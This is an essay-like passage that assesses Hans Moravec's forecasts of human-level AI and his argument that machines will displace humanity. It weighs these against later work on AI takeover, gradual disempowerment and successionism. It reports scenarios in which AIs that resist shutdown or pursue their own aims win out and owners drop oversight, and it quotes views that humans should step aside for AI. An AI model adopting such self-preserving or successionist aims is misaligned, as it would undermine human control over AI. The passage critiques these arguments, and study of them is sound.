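Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought the complaint was unfair for another reason. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he compares Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he takes to be 2010 to 2020, with what most people believed at the time, that such machines were nowhere close and not worth thinking about. He finds the forecast impressive by comparison, given that nobody had a plan for building the technology. Karnofsky then expected AI that transforms the world around 2060, and he pointed out that if Yudkowsky was right to expect it sooner, Moravec had done even better.

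Karnofsky also proposed using such calculations more modestly, as a rough upper limit on the date, because once people can afford to build an intelligent machine by a crude and expensive method, somebody will either do so or find a cheaper one. This argument works only if the crude method is known to succeed given enough computing power. Moravec had no such method in 1976, so he couldn't have defended his date as an upper limit.

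### A forecast that erred the other way

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. She used several comparisons with biology, including the human brain and the whole of animal evolution, and worked out when developers could afford each amount. According to *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

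The blogger Scott Alexander returned to this forecast in 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and judged it about twenty years too late. Cotra had been close on the price of computing and on how much companies would spend, but she had assumed that better methods would make each unit of computing about 30 percent more effective every year, and the actual gain was about 200 percent. She based her figure mainly on Hernandez and Brown's result for image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had little left to gain, and adjusted it downward. She had written that she worked less on this part of the model than on any other.

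Cotra's approach implied that the effective computing power behind the best models would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. An increase of twelve powers of ten, roughly the gap Alexander has in mind, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the measured rates into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model, he got a date of 2030.

Moravec's first date was too early. Cotra's median looks too late, though this judgment is provisional because it rests on newer forecasts, not on an actual arrival date. Both used sound curves for hardware prices. Others could check and replace Cotra's number for software progress, but Moravec wrote only that software "keeps pace," which left no figure to correct.

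Alexander also thinks Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but wrong to expect a new kind of method to invalidate the calculation before human-level machines arrived. The largest surprise so far, in his view, came around 2024, when developers began having models compute for longer before answering. He thinks this change was too small to be the upheaval Yudkowsky expected, but a defender of Yudkowsky could reasonably disagree, because Cotra's model did not account for it.

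### The dates in late 2026

When Alexander wrote, early in 2026, AI systems could handle tasks that take a person hours and were close to handling a full day's work. As of December, the best models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They are less dependable in open-ended research, where they must decide what is worth doing, and robots remain well behind people at ordinary physical work in unfamiliar places. Machines have reached human equivalence in the full sense for many kinds of mental work, but not for everything a person can do.

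All the dates from the 1970s have therefore failed, the earliest by about forty years. *Mind Children* predicted human-level machines within forty years, by 2028, and that date no longer looks rash. In 1998 Moravec suspected that his new timetable was "too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run". It had four generations of robots, a decade apart, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a person, with humanlike reasoning coming last. Computers are now far better at reasoning than robots are at tidying a room, so the timetable was wrong about the order as well as the dates.

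Moravec was also wrong about the price. He had come to expect humanlike machines to run on personal computers, because researchers used them. Developers instead train the leading models in data centers that cost billions of dollars. This is closer to the project the size of the Apollo program that he remembered proposing in 1974 and had given up on by the end of the 1970s.

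## Why Moravec expected machines to displace humans

Moravec's price forecast ends with thinking machines that cost about as much as a pocket calculator. In the last section of the Analog essay, Moravec asks what would happen after that, and concludes that people would become a vanishing fraction of their own civilization. The 1977 version makes the same case in the same words. The space essay restates it at greater length and adds a reply to readers who would rather stop. The argument has five steps:

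1. A machine as clever as a person costs less to make and maintain, never tires, and can work where people can't survive.
2. Such machines can work as programmers and engineers, so each generation can design a smarter and cheaper one.
3. Societies compete, and those that expand fastest eventually dominate.
4. In space, which has the most room for expansion, a society of machines can double much faster than a society of people.
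5. The ratio of people to machines therefore approaches zero.

Moravec also assumed that machines would have senses and limbs as good as a person's, because the technology of the 1970s already outperformed them in many respects. This was true of telescopes and cranes, but robots still lack a person's dexterity. All the mining and building he expected in space depends on the assumption.

### Cheap and tireless workers

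If a machine that can do a clerk's job costs $1,000, lasts five years and uses $100 worth of electricity a year, its owner pays $300 a year for the work. That is less than a thirtieth of what an American worker earned in 1978. Once employers can buy as many of these machines as they like, no clerk can earn much more than $300 a year for the same job.

Economists' standard objection is comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because every hour she spends typing is an hour away from legal work. In the same way, people could find useful work even if machines did everything better. But the principle does not guarantee a living wage. The lawyer hires a secretary because her own time is limited, and if she could buy a copy of herself for $1,000, she would have the copy do the typing instead.

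Some jobs might survive because customers want a person to do them. Fans still follow the human chess championship, for example, even though programs now beat every human player. But such jobs would not slow the growth of the machine population. In the space essay, Moravec asks what he will do when a computer can write the article and do his research better than he can, but he does not answer.

Forty-five years later, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made much the same comparison between people and machines in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), and added speed to the list of machines' advantages. Microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons, he writes, so even at the lower figure an AI would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second. This overstates the advantage, because a brain does far more each time its neurons fire than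 a processor does in one clock cycle. A computer with hardware just powerful enough to match a brain would think at about human speed. His stronger point is that an AI can copy itself perfectly, while people need nine months of pregnancy and about 20 years of upbringing to produce another adult.

### Machines that design machines

Moravec thought machines' most significant advantage was that they could improve the software and hardware "which make them what they are." In the 1976 paper, he had described better programs only as an aid to human programmers. He now expected them to replace the programmers, with each generation smarter and more cost-effective than the last. The statistician I. J. Good had published a similar idea in 1965, predicting an "intelligence explosion" once a machine could design better machines than people can.

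Moravec saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. If a $1,000 computer could match a person, a $10 million one would have 10,000 times as much hardware. He did not say how its owner would use that hardware. It might run 10,000 ordinary workers, or one worker who thought 10,000 times as fast. Neither is the same as a mind that understands things no person could.

The space essay distinguishes the machines' physical growth, which speeds up when space industry no longer needs people, from their intellectual growth, which speeds up when they become smarter than people. Either change could happen without the other. Machines of human ability could fill the asteroid belt with factories, while a few machines smarter than people could stay in a laboratory on Earth. Machines that never learned to improve their own design could still outnumber people, but they would continue to need human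 engineers.

### Doubling times in space

In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill was promoting rotating habitats in which thousands of people could live in orbit. Moravec expected people to build some of them. But a habitat needs air, pressure, artificial gravity and, as he put it, decoration, while a machine could live in open space "and love it". He compared the Apollo program, which he priced at $40 billion, with the two Viking landers that reached Mars in 1976 for $1 billion. The usual figure for Apollo is about $25 billion, but Viking was still far cheaper. This compares only prices, because the Viking landers could not walk around and pick up an interesting rock. Moravec acknowledged the difference, writing that the landers would have told us more than Apollo if they had been as capable as people.

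Moravec imagined solar-powered machines mining the asteroids and delivering the material to automatic plants, where robots would build more robots and more plants. The system would grow exponentially as long as it reproduced faster than it wore out. If a factory takes two years to build a copy of itself and lasts ten, a hundred factories produce 50 new ones a year and lose ten, so their number doubles in about two years. The human population was growing by about 1.8 percent a year in the 1970s, which doubles it in 39 years. Moravec gave no doubling times and wrote only that the machine society's would be much shorter than the human one's.

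Nobody has yet built an O'Neill habitat or a factory that can reproduce itself from raw materials. But space exploration has so far relied mostly on machines, as Moravec expected. Machines have visited every planet, while no person has traveled beyond the neighborhood of the Moon. More than 10,000 working satellites now orbit the Earth, compared with about ten people.

According to the Analog essay, the first societies in space would be partnerships of people and machines. As the machines improved, the people would become a "parasitic drag", and communities with fewer people would grow faster. The size of this effect depends on how much output goes to supporting the people. For example, three colonies might each start with an output of 1 and be able to double it every year by reinvesting everything. The first has no people, the second uses 0.5 a year to support a fixed number of people, and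 the third gives its people half of its output.

| Colony | Start | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Fixed cost for people | 1 | 1.5 | 512.5 | 524,288.5 |
| Half of output for people | 1 | 1.5 | 58 | 3,325 |

The colony that supports a fixed number of people falls one year behind its rival without people and stays there, at about half the rival's size. Its output grows but its people's upkeep does not, so supporting them soon takes almost none of that output. Moravec overlooked that the same growth that makes people a tiny minority also shrinks the share of output they need. People hold a colony back indefinitely only if they claim a constant share of its wealth, or if the machines have to wait for them.

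Waiting for human approval is probably the more serious problem. If a person has to approve every important decision, faster machines only add to the decisions waiting for approval. Hendrycks expects companies to check their AIs carefully at first, then drop the checks for efficiency after months or years without needing to correct anything. Competition therefore gives a society a much stronger reason to stop involving people in its decisions than to stop feeding them.

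### Outnumbered, outclassed, powerless or extinct

The essays run together four outcomes that could happen separately:

- **Outnumbered:** there are far more machines than people.
- **Outclassed:** machines do everything that matters better than people do.
- **Powerless:** people can no longer decide what happens to them.
- **Extinct:** there are no people left.

Moravec's last step, about the ratio, establishes only that machines outnumber people. Suppose there are always 4 billion people, roughly the population of 1976, and that a thousand intelligent machines double in number every year:

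Machines after t years = 1,000 × 2^t

After 22 years there is about one machine for each person. After 32 years there are about a thousand, and after 42 years more than a million, so people make up less than a millionth of the total even though nobody has died or become poorer. If the human population also grew, doubling every 39 years, there would still be half a million machines per person after 42 years. Growth like this can't last, because at 100 kilograms each, the machines would use up the whole asteroid belt after about 54 years, when there would be 6 billion of them for every person.

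None of Moravec's five steps leads to human extinction, and he acknowledged this in the space essay: "Humans will not necessarily become fewer, but the machines will multiply faster." Yet he seems to have thought extinction quite likely. A few paragraphs earlier he had written that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", and soon after the sentence about machines multiplying he wrote that a human community could be reconstituted from stored information if the occasion arose, which would be necessary only if the community no longer existed.

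Moravec gives no separate argument for the most important step in his case, from humans being outclassed to their being powerless. He writes that machines will be "the bulk of the intelligent activity in the solar system" and will inherit the universe, as if power automatically went to whoever did most of the thinking. Being outnumbered is harmless in itself. Ants outnumber people by more than a million to one, and the satellites in orbit outnumber astronauts by about a thousand to one. Being outclassed is more serious, but the world's best chess players have lived with being outclassed by computers for decades.

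The novelist Samuel Butler had made a similar prediction in 1863, writing that people would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man." The comparison is grimmer than it looks, because the number of horses and mules on farms in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Tractors made the animals less useful, so their owners bred fewer of them. People, unlike horses, decide how many children to have, and can keep doing so as long as they control their own food, land and laws. Whether machines that outclass people would also reduce their numbers depends on whether people keep that control.

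*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks although they may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. Moravec's ratio concerns a share, so it supports at most the relative kind.

### Competition without hostile machines

Moravec expected people to be outclassed "regardless of how benevolent these machines are made", because the machines would be cheaper and more capable and some societies would use more of them than others. Many other arguments about dangerous AI begin with what the machines want. One of the best known holds that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the goal. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go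 Feral* (2026), that this rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and wanting are related. Moravec's argument does not depend on who is right in that dispute.

The space essay puts this in biological terms, calling machines "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". A species' niche is the way it survives, including what it eats and where it lives. Biologists have long held that two species with exactly the same niche can't share a place forever, because the one that uses the scarce resource better will crowd out the other, even if neither attacks.

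But the comparison works against part of his case. Moravec expected machines to win in space mainly because they thrive on hard radiation and raw sunlight, which would kill a person. A factory on an asteroid therefore wouldn't compete with people. The niches overlap on Earth, where people and machines would compete for the same jobs, energy and land. The machines would have their greatest advantage where people don't live, and they could fill the solar system while people kept the Earth. For people to lose the Earth as well, the machines or their owners would have to want it and get past whatever protected it.

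Hendrycks gives the biology a firmer basis. He uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

1. Individuals vary.
2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.

None of the three conditions requires genes, and AI systems satisfy all of them, because developers make many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells. Moravec assumed that machines could stay benevolent and argued that they would displace people anyway. Hendrycks thinks competition would also erode their benevolence, because he expects selection to favor selfish AIs, meaning those that spread themselves at other people's expense, whatever their intentions. A company might instruct its AI never to break the law, while a rival instructs its own only to avoid getting caught. The rival's AI has more options and will usually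 earn more. An AI that is hard to switch off will also outlast one that is easy to switch off.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but consider these a bare minimum. Evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and it becomes less so when intelligent designers choose what to copy. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Breeders select dogs as ruthlessly as nature selects wolves, but they can select for docility. Customers for AI will often want obedience too, so even fierce competition between companies need not produce selfish machines. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could gravely endanger people if they "go feral", reproducing on their own without human supervision. Moravec's self-reproducing factories would come close to this if their owners stopped watching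 them.

Domestication answers Hendrycks better than it answers Moravec. A perfectly obedient machine can still do everybody's job for $300 a year, and employers may choose it for its obedience.

Moravec wrote that societies are "as surely subject to evolutionary pressures as biological organisms". Boudry and Friederich, in passing, list empires and human societies among the marginal cases of natural selection, because these grow and shrink but don't clearly reproduce. A failing society, unlike a failing species, can also copy its rivals. Japan did this after 1868, when it adopted Western industry and weapons and avoided becoming a colony. So Moravec was wrong that failing social systems must "wither and die". But imitation spreads machines just as well. If every country automates because its rivals have done so, people lose their place in all of them, even if no society dies.

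### A country that stops alone

Moravec anticipated the objection that people could decline to build such machines. He conceded in the space essay that any sane person might want to delay them as long as possible. But if the United States alone halted technological development, he wrote, it would soon fall to the military power of the Soviet Union or the economic success of its trading partners. The ideals behind the decision would then matter as little to the world as the opinions of religious cults.

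How soon one country falls behind another depends on the difference in their growth rates. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 5 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first will be 2.6 times as large after 50 years. That is a serious loss for the slower country, but it has plenty of time to change course. If machines let the first economy double every year instead, it will be more than 700 times as large after ten years. Moravec's warning is therefore weak for ordinary technology but strong for the machines he had in mind, provided that they multiply as fast as he expected.

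The Cold War offers a test on a smaller scale. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, and did not succumb to anyone. It could do so safely because it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed a 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, though this brought no visible advantage. A country can evidently give up a technology alone if it has a substitute, but machines that can do any job have no obvious substitute, and an agreement without inspections may not hold.

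Moravec's argument depends on competition between societies, so it would be weaker if they agreed on a limit and stopped competing over it. Hendrycks accepts that "unprecedented" global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and so thwart natural selection. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think that restraint by only some countries would fail, because the others would gain on them. Moravec called general agreement an "unlikely miracle", but never argued that it was impossible. He also called it evil, because he believed that humanity would eventually die out without progress.

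*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, is more hopeful about coordination. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and truthful AI advisers could warn everyone of what was coming. The situation would probably resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both cheat. When the game is repeated, each player can punish cheating in the next round, so cooperation can last.

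This works only if there is a next round. If the number of machines doubles every year, a country that cheated secretly for three years would have eight times as many as its rivals by the time they noticed, and might be too strong to punish. The argument for cooperation is much stronger if machine populations grow slowly, or if inspectors can find a hidden data center within months.

Resistance could also come from inside a country. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kulveit and colleagues, among others, describe societies that slide toward catastrophe without resisting. Their scenarios include feedback that speeds up the slide but none that slows it. Jedlička points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the agricultural laborers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Workers threatened by AI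 are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing, as Hollywood's writers were when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ so much.

All this applies even more to Moravec, because the displaced people in his account do nothing at all. In the space essay, the opponents of technology are only a "vociferous minority". Even so, Jedlička's examples are not encouraging. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived; their employers kept the machines. If countries adopt AI at different speeds, Moravec would expect the faster ones to put pressure on the slower ones.

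### Who owns the machines

In the space essay, Moravec wrote that a small fraction of what the asteroid factories produced "could make someone very, very rich." The "someone" is evidently a person. Just as the owner of a shipping line need not know how to sail, people who own the machines can stay in charge even when the machines outnumber and outclass them. Moravec did not follow up the remark.

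*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops this objection in full. People will stop earning wages, but if AIs earn none either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, these may fall to the cost of running a computer, because factories can quickly make more computers. If AIs earned more than that, governments could tax most of it away. On this view, competition pushes power toward the few people who own most of the capital. All people could still lose power after engineers learn to make AI do what its owners want, but the notes put the chance of this at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals.

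*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes the hoped-for result as humanity living like landlords, drawing rent from an economy to which it contributes little or nothing. The essay accepts that this is possible but argues that ownership alone will not secure it. Ownership is a legal claim, and somebody has to enforce it. Today the police, judges and soldiers who enforce it are people, and governments depend on ordinary people for taxes and labor. Kulveit and colleagues think that much of citizens' protection comes from this dependence, more than from voting. A state that gets its revenue and security from machines can neglect its citizens without weakening itself.

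That explains how most people could lose power, but not how a president or the head of an AI company could, since they would still be giving the orders. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sketches how even they might lose it. With about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs of countries competing, sellers might do best with AIs that flatter their users and pursue some aims of their own. Because this was profitable, people would come to believe it was fine. Those who disagreed would use AI less and own less of the world each year. The notes describe this scenario as plausible but not convincing.

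Moravec needed to explain how machines that work for their owners would become machines that inherit the universe, but his essays skip that step. The most likely route is the decision queue. Owners who insist on understanding what their machines do will fall behind owners who don't, and those who stop checking may eventually lose control of machines they still own. This is a reasonable fear, but it assumes that checking stays slow. If people can trust other machines to do the checking, they may be able to stay in control without falling far behind.

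### Whether expansion decides the matter

Moravec measures success by growth throughout his argument. He writes that the societies that can sustain "the most rapid expansion" will dominate "sooner or later". In the long run the fastest growers will certainly make up most of what exists, but a small share of a growing total need not be a defeat. Switzerland, for example, has a tiny share of the world's economy and has not fought a foreign war since 1815.

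Growth can also be measured in different ways. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, refuse much modern technology, including connection to the electric grid, and are close to what Moravec meant by a cult whose opinions don't matter. There were about 5,000 of them in 1900, and there are now more than 400,000. Their population doubles about every 20 years, far faster than the rest of the American population. By that measure they are one of the most successful societies in the country, though they have very little of its wealth or military power. They can live as they do because the United States, which they do not run and could not defend, protects their property and exempts them from some of its laws. People in a civilization of machines would need a similar arrangement, and its safety would depend on who could cancel it.

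## Whether being succeeded by machines would be good

People who expect machines to take over from humanity do not always welcome it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a leading AI company who thought a superintelligent machine would rule people permanently and saw no way to prevent it. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he preferred it to everyone dying. Someone else might think machines would make excellent heirs but doubt that anyone will build them. Evidence about chip prices or robot factories therefore can't settle whether succession would be good, and Moravec needed separate reasons for thinking it would be.

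He gave them briefly, straight after predicting that machines would inherit the universe. "This may not be as bad as it sounds," Moravec wrote in the Analog essay, and he offered four reasons:

1. Everyone dies anyway, and people live on only through their children and their culture.
2. The machines would descend from human culture, though not from human genes.
3. They could preserve everything people consider important, including the information needed to rebuild human beings.
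4. Some disaster will sooner or later destroy a civilization that stops growing.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, rejected this kind of conclusion in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He argued that people should keep some decisions away from computers, however capable they become, because those decisions call for wisdom and compassion that come from living a human life. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask. Someone who agrees with him could accept all of Moravec's forecasts and still see no reason to be glad if they came true.

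### Dying and dying out

Moravec's first reason starts from the fact that people care about what happens after their deaths. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live to old age but that everyone else will die thirty days later. He thinks most people would lose interest in much of what they now do, even though their own lives would be no shorter. A cancer researcher, for example, would have little reason to continue. This supports Moravec's claim that people depend on having successors, but machine successors would not give the cancer researcher a reason to continue, because machines don't get cancer.

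The fact that everyone dies also doesn't make it acceptable to displace people who are still alive, just as it doesn't make murder acceptable.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, separates two questions that Moravec treats as one. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if people suffer or die early against their will. Torres and others who hold what Torres calls equivalence views think nothing else about extinction is bad. People who hold further-loss views think the absence of people afterwards is also a loss.

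Suppose, for example, that people freely chose to have so few children that each generation was half the size of the one before. Eight billion people would become fewer than 40,000 after 18 generations, or about 540 years. Torres cites 40,000 as a high estimate of the smallest population with enough genetic variety to persist. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened, whether or not machines carry on, but on a further-loss view, what comes next matters a great deal. Torres lists several things that might be lost, and machines could make up for some of them better than others.

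| Possible loss | Could machines make up for it? |
|---|---|
| Future happy lives | Only if the machines are conscious and live well |
| Unfinished projects, such as a complete science | Probably, since they could continue the work |
| Perhaps the only beings that can act on moral grounds | Only if the machines can do so too |
| Human descendants with far longer and better lives | Not unless some of the machines began as people |

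Moravec's case is therefore fairly good when the alternative is an empty universe, but in most of his argument the alternative is a universe in which people continue, with or without machines. He expected thinking machines within ten to thirty years, so most of the people they displaced would already have been born. Torres's first question, about the process, would matter to all of them. Moravec never described how the human population might end, or said whether anyone would have a choice.

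### The comparison with children

In the Analog essay, Moravec called the machines "progeny of our minds" and "our offspring". His 1998 book, *Robot*, develops the comparison. In a passage that Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) quotes, he says he is less alarmed than many people because he considers future machines "ourselves in more potent form". He goes on to say that people should give them every advantage and bow out when they themselves have nothing left to contribute. He also adds an idea that the 1970s essays lack, that tame machines could support people in comfort, at least for a while, as grown children can look after elderly parents.

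The comparison to children has some force, since parents expect their children to take over and to hold values the parents find strange, and they don't ask the neighbors' permission to have them. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards), makes the same comparison. Kulveit, first author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes him as saying that people guide and teach their children but let them "grow into their own beings".

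But children normally take over as their parents retire and die, while a 30-year-old clerk who loses her job to a $1,000 machine still has half a century to live. A new child also doesn't push aside everybody else's children, whereas in Moravec's future both a mother and her daughter give way to machines. He appeals to the feelings parents have for their children to defend an outcome in which those children lose their place. Kulveit makes this point in a list of replies to successionism, the current name for the view that AI should succeed humanity. He writes that most people want their children to inherit the future, and that the main ways to bring about a succession against their wishes are force and trickery.

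People who had permanently lost power to machines could not campaign for new laws if they disliked the results, and their grandchildren could not undo whatever had gone wrong. Both remedies were available after the printing press and the steam engine, which a defender might cite as other changes that nobody consented to.

Sutton discussed consent in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He began with a forecast in four steps:

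1. No government or organization speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will go beyond the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Moravec concluded that AI, or people enhanced by AI, would inevitably succeed humanity. He treated people's feelings about this as a separate matter, and even as a choice. People can regard the machines as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. He recommended pride, partly because he saw the change as one of the great stages in the history of the universe. In his account, stars formed from dust, planets formed around them, life arose on planets, and living things are now giving rise to beings that they design and understand.

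Patel accepted the forecast but was not reassured. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would willingly hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were family. Sutton answered that most people have little control over the world now and that its condition is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind was coming. He suggested treating AI the way sensible parents treat children, by teaching it to be honest and ready to refuse harmful requests, without planning its whole life.

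Sutton then agreed that any change should be voluntary, which he called very important. This is hard to reconcile with his four steps. If nobody speaks for humanity, nobody can consent on its behalf, and if the outcome is inevitable, it will come whether or not individuals agree. In the interview he allowed for bad outcomes, but according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he told an audience at the National University of Singapore that the result would be an "unalloyed good". *The future of AI*, a summary of another of his talks, describes AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and says people should therefore embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". But the fact that something is inevitable, as death is, is no reason to be proud of it.

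### What a record preserves

The two popular essays differ on how likely the machines are to keep what people value. In the Analog essay, Moravec wrote that the machine society "can, and for its own benefit probably should", take it along. In the space essay, he wrote that the machine civilization "will certainly" do so. He gave no new evidence for the added certainty, and he did not explain in either essay what would make the machines do it.

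The phrase "for its own benefit" is the only hint of a motive. Moravec seems to have had useful knowledge in mind, because near the end of both essays he recommends storing the knowledge accumulated through evolution, from the memories of whales to the DNA of the simplest organisms. He points out that genes and ideas now disappear when species die out.

Storing a human genome would certainly take a machine society little effort. A genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, so it would have filled the main memory of about 650 PDP-10s, but it now fits easily on a telephone. Even a slight interest in people would be enough reason for the machines to keep a copy.

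If a machine civilization kept records of humans, that would not mean it valued them. Scientists have published the genome of the smallpox virus, and two laboratories still hold live samples, although nobody wants the disease back. Even a record made with affection can leave out what mattered to the people it describes. The last native speaker of Eyak, an Alaskan language, died in 2008. Linguists had compiled a dictionary and made recordings, but Eyak speakers had mostly valued talking to one another, which those records could not preserve.

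Moravec did go further than an archive. He wrote that machines could reconstitute living people and a whole community "if an appropriate circumstance ever arose". The machines would decide which circumstances were appropriate, and they might never find any. They would also have to bring up the first children themselves, since genes do not come with parents. And unless the archive held minds as well as genes, the rebuilt community would consist of new people. (Whether a stored mind could bring back the original person is a question about mind transfer.)

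Competition makes the lack of a motive for machines to keep humans more serious. Moravec expected the people in mixed communities to become a "parasitic drag". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, finds it implausible that superior beings would keep a species that served no purpose and used resources they could put to better use.

Torres is right about the motive but probably exaggerates how much the machines would give up by leaving the Earth its sunlight, since the Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. But people building roads destroy ants' nests that they could often avoid at little expense, because nobody in charge cares about the ants. Human survival would depend on whether the machines, or their owners, cared about people. Moravec did not explain how builders could make machines care, or how that concern would last through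 many generations of redesign.

### Growing in order to survive

Moravec's fourth and most practical reason is that holding back the growth of culture is, as he wrote in the Analog essay, "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide". He argued that sooner or later there would be a deadly virus, an asteroid, an exploding Sun or an invasion by beings who had not held back their own growth. In the space essay he added to this list a black hole that swallows the galaxy.

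The Sun can't explode in the way Moravec feared, since a nova requires a burnt-out star with a close companion. But the Earth will probably become too hot for people in about a billion years, so he was right that nobody can stay on it forever.

In the space essay, Moravec also gave a more careful version of the argument. A larger culture can cope with larger disasters, and larger disasters happen less often. A culture that grows fast enough therefore has "a finite chance of surviving forever." This is correct as mathematics. If p1 is the chance of destruction in the first century, p2 in the second, and so on, then:

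Chance of surviving n centuries = (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pn)

Suppose the risk in the first century is 10 percent.

| Risk in later centuries | Survives 10 centuries | Survives 100 centuries | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0% |
| 10% divided by the number of the century | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| Halves every century | 81% | 81% | 81% |

A steady risk, however small, eventually destroys any civilization. The same is true of a risk that falls too slowly, as in the second row. Moravec's claim therefore needs the words "sufficiently rapidly."

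He mistakenly counted only the dangers that growth reduces. New technology also creates dangers, and Torres notes that the risk of extinction now seems to come mostly from technology rather than from asteroids or volcanoes. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and the chance that badly directed AI causes an existential catastrophe within a century, either by killing everyone or by permanently ruining humanity's prospects, at about 1 in 10. If both guesses are right, the AI risk is about as large as the natural risk over a hundred thousand years. Both numbers are rough, but the AI estimate would have to be hundreds of times too high for the natural risk of the next few centuries to be a good reason to hurry.

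Moravec's examples also don't require replacing people. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. People chose the target, and the spacecraft steered itself over the last stretch. AI systems can help design vaccines that protect people. Humanity would need settlements elsewhere to survive the Earth's destruction, and machines could build and maintain them. These examples support having more and better machines, but not having fewer people or giving them less say.

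Moravec's deadly virus is an odd example. Machines would be immune to it, but their immunity wouldn't save anyone who caught it. The civilization would survive only in the sense that the machines would. Moravec can call this humanity's survival, and a halt to progress "suicide", only by assuming that the machines are humanity's continuation, which is what he was trying to show. A reader who thinks of them as strangers will see humanity die out in both cases, though in one the machines would remain.

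### Whether the heirs would feel anything

If the machines are not conscious, they will not enjoy or suffer anything. They could fill the galaxy with factories and telescopes, but nobody would find any of it beautiful or interesting. Anyone who thinks that value depends on experience would consider this about as good as an empty universe.

Moravec did not discuss whether the machines would be conscious. He wrote that a machine could live in open space "and love it", and he ended the Analog essay with a bubble of intelligence spreading outwards, "converting non-life into mind". He apparently took it for granted that whatever thinks also feels. Many philosophers and scientists who study consciousness think that possible, but nobody has shown it, and there is no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious.

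The question of whether machines feel also creates a difficulty within Moravec's argument. In the early stages, the machines are what he called "obedient and able slaves", who work without rest until their owners replace them with something cheaper. This is harmless if they feel nothing, but appalling if they feel what a person would. In the last stage, the machines inherit the universe, which is worth celebrating mainly if they do feel. Moravec could resolve this by supposing that only the later machines are conscious, or that the early ones enjoy their work, but he would have to explain how their owners could tell.

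According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. He may be right, but a being can have a right to decent treatment without having a right to take over, just as slaves could be freed without replacing their owners.

Some later defenders of succession make it conditional on the machines being conscious. Faggella's podcast interview with the British astronomer Martin Rees is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". But consciousness alone is not a sufficient reason to step aside, since eight billion people are already conscious and that does not oblige anyone else to step aside for them.

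Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research company, also requires what he calls a "worthy successor", which he defines as an entity that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value" (quoted in TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*). Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes people have a moral duty to bring about a superior species and then make way for it.

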